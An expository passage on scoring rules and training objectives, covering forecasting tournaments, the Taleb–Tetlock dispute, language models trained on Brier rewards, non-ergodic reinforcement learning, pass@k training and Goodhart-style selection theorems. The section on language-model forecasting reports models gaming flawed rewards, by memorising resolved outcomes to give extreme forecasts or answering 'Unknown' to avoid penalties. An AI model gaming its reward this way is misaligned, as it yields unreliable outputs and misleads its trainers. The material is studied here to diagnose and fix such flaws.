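Forecasting tournaments mostly ask yes/no questions. If $Y$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, its mean is the event's probability, so squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score in this setting, rewards an honest probability. The log score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives a better expected score than reporting anything else.

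They punish mistakes differently, however. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, her expected penalty rises by

$$\text{Brier: } (p-q)^2, \qquad \text{log: } p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose a forecaster reports 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. This worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.00008, exactly as much as reporting 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. It worsens her expected log score by 0.014, nearly 90 times as much as the same error near 50%. An insurer that relied on her forecast, and would lose a billion dollars if the event happened, would estimate its expected loss at $1 million instead of $10 million.

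Even with the log score, it takes many questions to detect her. With 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and in that case she beats an honest rival on both scores. The honest forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 2,000 questions with the Brier score and 1,100 with the log score.

### Taleb and Tetlock on yes/no forecasts

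A correct probability may still be a poor guide to losses. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall because he believes that a fall, though unlikely, would be very large. The bet therefore has a positive expected return, although his manager thinks it contradicts his forecast.

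For losses above a threshold $k$, the contribution to the expected loss is

$$E\big[Y\,\mathbf{1}_{\{Y>k\}}\big] = k\,P(Y>k) + \int_k^\infty P(Y>y)\,dy$$

The first term multiplies the probability of crossing the threshold by the loss at the threshold. It leaves out how far losses may go beyond the threshold. For a normal distribution and a threshold that losses exceed once in 10,000 cases, the full amount is only 6% larger than the first term. For the Pareto payments described earlier, the full amount is 11 times the first term at every threshold.

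The probability of exceeding a threshold can also fall while the expected loss from exceeding it rises. Suppose the standard deviation of the logarithm in the flood forecast rises from 1.5 to 3 and the mean stays at £3.1 million. The chance that damage exceeds the mean falls from 23% to 7%, but the years in which it does so supply 93% of expected damage instead of 77%. A forecaster who correctly lowered her probability would be reporting a smaller chance of an event that does more damage on average when it happens.

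The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies and identified unusually accurate participants, whom he called superforecasters. He once agreed with much of this argument. Taleb and Tetlock (2013) warned in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that decision makers confuse yes/no bets with open-ended exposures and that using one to hedge the other can be disastrous.

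The two men fell out publicly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" and said that using tournaments to assess tail risks violated elementary probability theory. They cited an estimate that the tail exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1, which would make the mean infinite. They wanted policy makers to study the shape of the tail, as Dutch engineers do when designing dykes for extreme sea levels.

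Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that assessing tails had never been the aim. The intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups.

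Tetlock and colleagues see the two programmes as complementary. Better forecasters give policy makers a better trade-off between missed disasters and false alarms. In their illustration, officials who want warning of 84% of real events must accept false alarms for 67% of non-events with ordinary forecasters, but only 50% with superforecasters. Where to set the threshold for an alarm is a separate question about values. They also argue that Taleb himself needs probabilities to distinguish a serious risk from a far-fetched story.

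They concede that the benefit of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. For tail risks, they would ask forecasters for whole distributions and use scores such as the log score, which heavily penalises giving a very low probability to an event that then happens.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the compromise. They argued that skill at predicting whether losses will cross a threshold "provides no information" about the expected loss beyond it. They also asked for evidence that better probabilities help decision makers, and doubted that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues had given an example more favourable to forecasting, in which intelligence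 briefings in autumn 2019 raise an American president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

The claim that a probability forecast carries no information about expected loss is too strong. If the tail exponent is known to be 1.1, the expected loss beyond a threshold is 11 times the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, so a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the expected loss. But the multiplier falls to 6 if the exponent is 1.2 and rises to 21 if it is 1.05, and a record of good yes/no forecasts at one threshold does not show which exponent is right. An insurer needs to know both the probability and the shape of the tail. Tetlock's evidence concerns only the probability, and only for events far more common than the ones Taleb worries about.

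### Prizes for the highest score

Tournaments can also undermine the incentive to forecast honestly that a proper score creates. Honesty gives a forecaster the best expected score, but a prize for the top rank makes her care about beating other people. Tetlock's project, for example, gave superforecaster status to the top 2% of participants.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to the one with the better score. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80% by her own estimate. Her expected Brier penalty also rises, from 0.16 to about 0.18, but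 that doesn't matter to her if she only wants the prize.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner can make honesty strictly best. Once the other reports are in, a finite number of yes/no events can produce only finitely many patterns of wins and losses for a forecaster. She can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must give her exactly the same chance of winning.

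Their solution is a lottery, which they call ELF. Let $R_i$ be one minus forecaster $i$'s Brier score on an event, and let $\bar R_{-i}$ be the average for her $n-1$ rivals. Her chance of winning is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n}\big(1 + R_i - \bar R_{-i}\big)$$

These chances add up to one, and each forecaster's chance rises with her own proper score. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

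A single lottery is barely better than a coin toss at finding the more accurate forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, this version is almost certain to select the best forecaster, but honest reporting is guaranteed to be a forecaster's best strategy only if learning the result of one event would not change anyone's beliefs about the others.

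It can also require many events. According to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), the number needed to find a near-optimal forecaster among $n$ forecasters grows in proportion to $n\log n$. The paper also shows that standard online-learning algorithms need only about $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ events to find one within $\varepsilon$ of the best, but organisers must then accept forecasts that are only approximately honest.

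Exaggeration does not always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But they argue that better methods of combining forecasts usually outperform simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

### Language models trained on forecasting scores

Since 2025, several teams have used these scores as rewards in training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so any flaw in the score can shape what the model learns.

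*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is not a proper score, and expects it to produce overconfident models. If one of two possible answers has a 70% chance of being right, a model that always gives that answer earns 0.7 on average, while a model that gives it 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time earns 0.58. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for the more likely answer towards 100%.

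Most of the forecasting work uses the negative Brier score instead. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied it to a model with 14 billion parameters. Its strict rule gave a response with no readable probability a reward of −1, the same as a completely confident wrong forecast. A softer rule, meant to keep training from collapsing, gave −0.25. An answer of 50% earns the same reward, so a model with no information about the outcome would gain nothing by giving a readable probability.

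Reported results are encouraging but modest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early work of this kind improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often events happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions and rewarded them once outcomes were known. The agents' forecasts improved over consecutive days of training.

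Proper scores have not prevented distortions. *Advancing Event Forecasting* warns that after enough training, models may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, and says this probably means they have stopped searching and reasoning properly. Repeating questions during training could explain the drift. Each question has already resolved one way, so a model that memorises the outcomes can earn a perfect score with extreme forecasts and learn nothing about new events. The paper suggests stopping training early, among other remedies.

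*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found a different problem when a model had to name an answer and state its confidence in it. Trained on the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. If a correct answer given with confidence $q$ scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average. "Unknown" at zero confidence always scores 0, so the model gains little by looking for a plausible guess.

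To fix this, the researchers added a point for a correct answer. In the same example, this raises the expected reward for the guess from 0.01 to 0.11. The model should still state its confidence honestly, because the extra point does not depend on the confidence it states. With the combined reward, the share of samples answered "Unknown" fell to about 4%. Accuracy was higher than with the Brier score alone, and the Brier score on validation questions was equally good.

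*AlphaBet* (2026) rewards an agent for its forecasts on successive dates and for following the required format. The paper divides the agent's shortfall from the best possible score into an information gap, from failing to find useful evidence, and a reporting gap, from stating a probability that the evidence does not support. This distinction helps with diagnosis because an agent can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little.

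*AlphaBet* also uses the Brier score in its main experiments and the log score only in a side comparison. A model trained on the Brier score loses almost nothing by reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. It is also unclear whether better scores lead to better decisions. The survey describes a model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions and notes that nobody has yet tested it in expert tournaments or with real money.

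## Training agents on something other than expected return

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to raise the expected return, which is the mean of the discounted sum of rewards:

$$J = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

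Engineers favour this objective partly because it splits into single steps. The value of a state $s$ equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that follows, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = E\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

An agent can improve its estimates of expected return after every step, without waiting for the run to end. But expected return is a mean, so a few runs with very high returns can outweigh many failures.

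### A standard algorithm loses the coin toss

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the coin that multiplies a stake by 1.5 or 0.6. It trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training algorithm, using the usual settings. The agent started with 100 units of wealth and chose what share to stake in each round.

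After 100,000 training episodes, each a complete play of the game, the learned policy played 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025, equivalent to losing about 1.3% a round. The mean was 115, and it rose to about 48,000 over a million runs, because the larger sample included more of the rare runs that made a fortune.

PPO learns from a limited sample of episodes, so it only approximates the expected return. The policy it learned was less harmful than staking everything but still lost money in the typical run. When the researchers instead rewarded the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median rose to 5,645. Always staking the Kelly fraction of one quarter would give a median of about 50,000, so the agent had found a profitable policy but not the best one. In some training runs it got stuck staking nothing.

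Average-reward reinforcement learning looks like a natural remedy, since it divides the total reward by the number of rounds and lets that number grow. However, it takes the expected value before it averages over time. For an agent that always stakes a share $f$, expected wealth per round is

$$\frac{E[W_T]}{T} = \frac{100\,(1+0.05f)^T}{T}$$

The expected return is largest at $f = 1$ however long the game lasts. Baumann and colleagues explain in their 2026 overview that taking the expected value removes the randomness that ruins individual agents.

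### Three ways to train for growth

Rewarding the logarithm works on the coin toss because the researchers knew that gains multiply. Usually nobody can tell the agent how its rewards combine, so Baumann and colleagues also developed a way to learn a suitable transformation from data:

1. Run the agent and record its accumulated return $R$ after every step.
2. Plot the logarithm of the squared next change against the current return, and fit a smooth curve. This gives an estimate $v(R)$ of how large the changes are at each level.
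3. Build the transformation $h(R) = \int dR/\sqrt{v(R)}$, which compresses the levels where changes are large.
4. Reward the agent for changes in $h(R)$ instead of changes in $R$.

In the coin toss, the size of a typical change is proportional to current wealth. The integral of $1/R$ is a logarithm, so the method recovers the right transformation whatever share the agent stakes. PPO trained with the learned transformation reached a median of about 17,500.

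The researchers then tried two standard tasks with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the policy after each complete episode. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in reacher it steers a jointed arm to a target. They lengthened the pole or one part of the arm between training and testing. The transformation helped slightly on cart-pole. On reacher, the agent trained in the ordinary way got close to the lowest possible reward after the change, while the agent trained with the transformation still performed well.

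These tests show some robustness to altered equipment, but that does not establish better growth along a single path. The method also aims only for changes with constant variance, which is necessary but not sufficient for changes of this kind to be ergodic. It needs a full record of returns before it can start learning, and its transformation depends on the accumulated return but not on the agent's state.

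Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation. They add an estimate of the time-average growth rate, $G$, to the usual objective:

$$(1-\lambda)\,E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda G$$

The setting $\lambda$ runs from zero, which gives ordinary training, to one. When gains multiply, the geometric mean of the growth factors (the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ factors) estimates $G$.

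Rewards in most tasks can be negative, which makes ratios and roots misleading. Sheng and Baumann therefore add up the rewards in a window of $N$ steps, call the total $\hat R$, and use

$$\hat G = \mathrm{sgn}(\hat R)\,|\hat R|^{1/N}$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps the sign of the total. They tested this on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In Lunar Lander, every non-zero $\lambda$ they tried gave a higher median than ordinary multi-step training, and in cart-pole most values did. Mean rewards rose as well. Baumann and colleagues report that the method also learns a winning policy on the coin toss with $\lambda = 1$.

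However, the modified formula is only loosely related to growth. With $N = 2$, a total of 100 counts as 10 and a total of −100 counts as −10, so it shrinks large losses as well as large gains. An agent trained on that term alone would prefer a 50% chance of losing 100 to losing 36 for sure. The method also works only with a limited list of actions, and engineers have to tune both $\lambda$ and $N$.

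A third approach leaves the rewards alone and changes the length of an episode. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, gave an agent a choice between multiplying its wealth by 1.2 for certain and taking a gamble that either doubles or halves it. Let $p$ be the chance of halving. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe option when $p$ passes 53%, and an agent that maximises growth should switch at 37%:

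$$p_E = \frac{2-1.2}{2-0.5} \approx 0.53, \qquad p_T = \frac{\ln 2-\ln 1.2}{\ln 2-\ln 0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Agents that made one choice per episode switched near the first point. When each episode had several rounds and wealth carried over between them, the switch moved towards the second point.

In another task, agents chose what share of their wealth to put into an investment that either tripled the money or left a fifth of it. If both outcomes are equally likely, the Kelly share is 37.5%, while investing everything maximises expected wealth. Agents again invested to maximise expected wealth after single-round training, and came close to Kelly's rule when each training episode repeated the investment. A single agent could also learn the right share for every probability of winning, but this took more training and longer episodes.

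This success is surprising because repeating the round does not change what the agent maximises. Expected wealth after 20 rounds is still highest if the agent invests everything. But 64% of that mean comes from runs with at least 19 wins, which happen about once in 50,000 attempts. An agent that always invested everything would see about two such runs in the 100,000 episodes of training. Verbruggen and colleagues likewise argue that typical outcomes dominate what the agent experiences.

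The remedy therefore seems to depend on training being too short for the agent to learn the true mean. A much longer run could in principle lead the agent back to investing everything. The loss function may also have helped, at least in the first task, because it penalised large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. This moves estimates from the mean towards the median, as absolute error does in forecasting.

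Researchers have tried all three methods only in simple environments. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody has a principled measure of how non-ergodic the usual test environments are. Without one, it is hard to know how much such methods could help elsewhere.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Other objectives protect an agent by making bad outcomes count for more, whether or not gains compound. One of the oldest is based on exponential utility, which researchers applied to sequential decisions in 1972. For a return $R$, it is

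$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk averse, and a positive one makes it risk seeking. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the mean. Suppose a policy earns 100 points with probability 99% and nothing otherwise, for a mean of 99. The policy is worth 98.3 with $\beta = -0.01$ but only 46 with $\beta = -0.1$. The right value of $\beta$ depends on the units of reward, so engineers who rescale the rewards must also rescale $\beta$.

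On the coin toss, Baumann and colleagues found that risk-averse agents trained this way always learned to stake nothing. Risk-seeking training failed because the numbers became too large for the computer. The objective suits growth that does not compound. With $\beta = -0.01$, the best stake is about 25 units at almost any level of wealth, which is 25% of 100 units but 0.25% of 10,000. An agent that followed this rule would gain about 1.2 units a round on average instead of compounding its wealth.

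An agent can also learn to minimise expected shortfall, by maximising its average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. When returns vary continuously, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla\big(-\mathrm{ES}_\alpha\big) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\{R\le q_\alpha\}}\,(R-q_\alpha)\,\nabla\ln P(\text{episode})\Big]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the quantile that marks off the worst cases and $\nabla \ln P(\text{episode})$ is the change to the policy that would make an episode more likely. Since $R - q_\alpha$ is negative in the tail, training makes the worst episodes less likely, especially those furthest below the quantile.

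With $\alpha = 5\%$, only 50 of every 1,000 episodes affect this direction. The other 950 just help to locate the quantile, so the agent would need 20 times as many episodes to have the same number to learn from as in ordinary training.

Sometimes the agent learns nothing even from the worst cases. Suppose a robot crashes in 40% of its episodes, always with a return of zero. The quantile is then also zero, so $R - q_\alpha$ is zero for every crash and the estimate gives no direction for improvement. Even if the robot found an excellent route in some of the other episodes, they don't count towards this objective.

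An engineer who mainly fears an absorbing state can limit the chance of reaching it instead:

$$\max\; E[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{absorbing state within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta$$

The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the limit itself. If each trip through the crowd carries a 1% risk, the delivery robot could make five such trips under a 5% lifetime limit, but any number under a 1% limit per trip.

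A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty for each failure, then raise the penalty while failures are too frequent and lower it when they are rare enough. This is difficult when the limit is strict, because rare failures are hard to measure. Engineers would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The agent also has to fail before it can learn from the penalty, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not with an expensive machine. Baumann and colleagues point to other methods that guarantee an agent will avoid unrecoverable states while it explores. These guarantees depend on the accuracy of assumptions about where those states lie.

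### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some recent training of language models moves in the opposite direction and rewards the best outcome in a group. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@8 of 34%. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that pass@k matches how people use language models, since they often ask several times and look for an answer that works. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it lenient but especially useful for difficult problems.

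It suits tasks such as programming, where software tests can pick out a correct answer and a failed attempt does little harm. It suits robotics less well, because a failed attempt may destroy the robot.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates how scoring an agent on the best of several attempts encourages risk. In its toy example, an agent aims at a point on a line, and its attempts scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the position reached, or zero if the position is beyond 1. For a single attempt, the best aim is about 0.86, so about 8% of attempts overshoot. If only the best of several attempts counts, the best aim is closer to 1, because overshooting on some attempts doesn't lower the score if another lands just short of 1.

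Walder and Karkhanis then trained two open language models. For each problem, the model produced 16 answers, and each answer earned credit for how much it raised the best score in groups of $k$ answers that included it, so a correct answer earned nothing in a group that already had another correct answer. The table compares ordinary training with training for the best of eight answers. The ARC-AGI-1 results cover only an easy subset of that collection of pattern puzzles.

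| Model and task | Pass@1, ordinary training (%) | Pass@1, best-of-eight training (%) | Pass@16, ordinary training (%) | Pass@16, best-of-eight training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | **22.2** | 20.7 | 42.6 | **48.4** |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | **51.2** | 48.6 | 56.8 | **61.9** |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | **37.7** | 35.8 | 61.0 | **71.9** |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | **67.4** | 63.6 | 72.8 | **79.3** |
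| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | **26.7** | 8.2 | **44.5** |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | **29.7** | 8.0 | **43.1** |

On mathematics and coding, the models lost 1.5 to 4 points on single attempts and gained 5 to 11 points over 16 attempts. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, they improved on both measures. Walder and Karkhanis think rewarding groups helped there by keeping the models' attempts varied. They also tried starting with groups of eight and switching to single attempts after 1,500 steps. The final model did as well as one trained the ordinary way on pass@1 and better on every larger $k$ they measured.

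The loss on single attempts is puzzling at first, because anything that raises $p$ on a problem also raises its pass@$k$. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain it by the way training combines many problems. In pass@$k$ training, the weight on a problem is the derivative

$$w(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 8$, a problem the model solves 5% of the time has a weight of 5.6, and one it solves 90% of the time has a weight below one in a million. All problems share the same model parameters, so a change that helps with a hard problem can make the model worse at an easy one. Suppose a training step raises success on the hard problem from 5% to 6% but lowers it on the easy one from 90% to 87%. Average pass@1 falls by one point, while average pass@8 rises by 2.7 points, because the model still almost always solves the easy problem within eight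 attempts.

Barakat and colleagues looked for this conflict in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. On average, the changes that would help with hard mathematics problems worked against overall pass@1. The researchers included only problems that the models almost always or almost never solved, which may make the conflict look stronger than it would be in ordinary training.

Barakat and colleagues also trained a smaller mathematics model for pass@8 and repeated the training five times. On a separate set of problems, its pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% after 500 steps, but its pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The directions of improvement for the two measures agreed slightly at the start and conflicted at every later checkpoint. They point out that pass@1 still matters when time or money is short, or when there is no reliable checker.

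Other researchers report that the trade-off is avoidable. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that exploring more varied answers also makes a model better at using what it has learned. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use the exponential objective with a positive $\beta$, which puts the objective between the average reward and the highest. They report that pass@$k$ consistently improved on six sets of mathematics problems, while pass@1 stayed the same or improved.

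Jiang and colleagues' method might do less harm because it weights problems more evenly than pass@8 does. With $\beta = 2$, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time counts about five times as much as one that it solves 90% of the time. Under pass@8, the ratio is about seven million. They add that several earlier pass@$k$ methods give no training signal once a model solves a problem often enough, whereas theirs always gives some.

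They also show that a preference for high rewards can help an agent stop repeating a mediocre action. In a test with 100 possible actions, the agent began by strongly favouring one that gave a reward of 0.6, although another gave 1. With ordinary training, the agent kept choosing the first, but with $\beta$ of at least 4 it found the better action. Setting $\beta$ too high slowed learning again.

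The models' starting points may explain some of the disagreement. The model that Barakat and colleagues trained already solved 70% of its test problems on the first attempt, so its success rate on easy problems could fall a long way. In the puzzle experiment, ordinary training left the models at 2% to 3%, so riskier attempts could not lower their success rate by much. Barakat and colleagues recommend checking whether the hardest problems conflict with overall pass@1 before choosing a large $k$, because two problem sets with the same average success rate can respond differently.

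## Choosing the highest score: how errors are selected along with quality

Most of the failures so far came from summarising the right outcome badly. The score $U$ can also include an error $X$, so that $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value. Selecting for a high score then also selects for a large positive error, even when the errors average zero across all options.

### The optimiser's curse

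Suppose a publisher asks readers to score 1,000 manuscripts. Each score is the sum of true quality $V$ and error $X$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 4.6 on average. Because quality and error have the same variance, each accounts for half of any given score on average, so the top-scoring manuscript will have an average true quality of only about 2.3.

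The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Each reader is unbiased, since a manuscript of quality $V$ gets a score of $V$ on average. The publisher is disappointed because she picks the manuscript with the highest score, and having the highest score is evidence that its reader overrated it.

A Bayesian correction removes the disappointment. When both quantities are normal with mean zero, the expected quality of a manuscript with score $u$ is

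$$E[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of quality and error. Here the fraction is one half, so the publisher should halve every score. She will then correctly expect 2.3, but she will still choose the same manuscript, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged. The best manuscript in the pile is worth about 3.2. To get closer to it she needs better measurements. If a second independent reader scored every manuscript and she averaged the two scores, her choice would be worth about 2.6.

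Shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. A manuscript that gets a 4 from a careless reader, whose errors have a variance of 3, has an expected quality of 1. One that gets a 3 from an ordinary reader has an expected quality of 1.5, so it is the better choice.

With normal errors, the curse means the chosen manuscript's quality should be expected to fall short of its score, but searching through more manuscripts still helps. The highest-scoring of a million manuscripts would score about 6.9 and have a quality of about 3.4. Both its quality and the gap between its score and quality are larger than they would be with fewer manuscripts.

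### A rare large error

Now suppose the readers make no mistakes, but a clerk's typing error adds 100 points to one manuscript in 1,000. So $X$ is 100 with probability 0.1% and otherwise 0, whatever the manuscript's quality. The publisher keeps every manuscript that scores at least $t$ and picks one of them at random. For any $t$ well below 100, the average quality of those she keeps is

$$E[V \mid U \ge t] \approx \frac{0.999\,\varphi(t)}{0.999\,P(V\ge t) + 0.001}$$

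where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The 0.001 in the denominator represents the mistyped manuscripts, which all pass and are of average quality.

| Minimum score | Share of all manuscripts kept | Share of those kept that the clerk mistyped | Average quality of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | **2.3** |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.9 |
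| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.1 |

Raising the minimum score from 1 to 2 removes mediocre manuscripts and improves the average. Raising it from 3 to 4 removes nearly all the excellent manuscripts and none of the mistyped ones, so the publisher does little better than choosing at random.

This two-point error stands in for a heavy-tailed one, but the two behave differently when the threshold is high enough. If the publisher demanded a score of 103, only manuscripts with both the error and a quality of at least 3 would pass, and their average quality would recover to about 3.3. A heavy-tailed error has no largest value, so raising the threshold would keep selecting bigger errors.

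Knowing how the errors arise would help her far more here than in the first example, because she could discard any score near 100 and choose the highest of the rest. With a heavy-tailed error, a cutoff is harder to choose because errors come in every size. But if quality is normally distributed and errors follow a power law, expected quality eventually falls back towards the average as the score rises, so a manuscript with a moderately high score is a better choice than the one with the highest score.

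### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same problem by examining how well the score still tracks quality among the highest-scoring options. In these terms, Goodhart's law holds in its weak form when the correlation between $U$ and $V$ in this group approaches zero, and in its strong form when the correlation becomes negative.

In the publisher's first example, the correlation is 0.71 across all manuscripts, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top one in a million. But average quality rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top one in a million, so further selection can still help when the correlation is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also work out a case where further selection stops helping. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold and average quality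 stops changing.

If the errors follow a power law instead, average quality rises, then falls back to what a random choice would give. A power-law error that exceeds some level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Among options that pass a high threshold, those of low quality needed larger errors to pass it, so they tend to overshoot it by more. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worst of these options.

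For this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on selection. If the correlation between score and outcome across all options is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share than about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive. The limit is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

The limit is much less strict when quality can also take extreme values. In one example where both quality and error follow power laws, selection did harm only when it was stricter than about one option in four million. If quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top options approaches one, and selecting harder works very well.

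### The threshold theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general results about keeping only options that score at least $t$. Their first threshold theorem gives conditions under which extreme selection achieves nothing. Quality and error must be independent, and quality must have a finite mean. The other two conditions concern the tails:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{P(X_1+X_2>t)}{P(X>t)} = 2, \qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{\,p}\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)} = 0 \ \text{ for some } p>1$$

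The left-hand condition, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two independent errors, makes the error subexponential. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. The right-hand condition requires extreme quality to be much rarer than extreme error. Under these conditions,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid U\ge t] = E[V]$$

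The proof starts from the fact that an option of quality $v$ passes the threshold only if its error is at least $t - v$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each quality by a weight proportional to

$$w_t(v) = \frac{P(X \ge t-v)}{P(X\ge t)}$$

A heavy tail is nearly flat far out, so this weight is close to one for every ordinary level of quality. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $x^{-3}$ and the threshold is 1,000. An option of quality 2 is then only 0.6% more likely to pass than one of quality 0. Options of exceptional quality could still raise the average in only two ways. Their quality could be almost enough to reach the threshold by itself, but this is too rare because quality has a much lighter tail than error. Or their quality and error could both be fairly large, but this is also much less likely than a single enormous error.

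A second theorem covers light tails. If quality and error are independent, quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, and

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{P(X>t+1)}{P(X>t)} = 0$$

then average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. Normal errors meet this condition. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 5, an option of quality 2 is about 4,700 times as likely to pass as one of quality 0. To prove the theorem, Kwa and colleagues take any level of quality $c$ and compare options below $c$ with options above $c+1$. The worse options need an error at least one unit larger, and as the threshold rises, that extra unit becomes so improbable that the better options take over.

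Exponential errors fall on the boundary between the two theorems' conditions and meet neither. The probability that the error exceeds a given level falls by the same factor with each additional unit. If quality is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the average quality of the selected options levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

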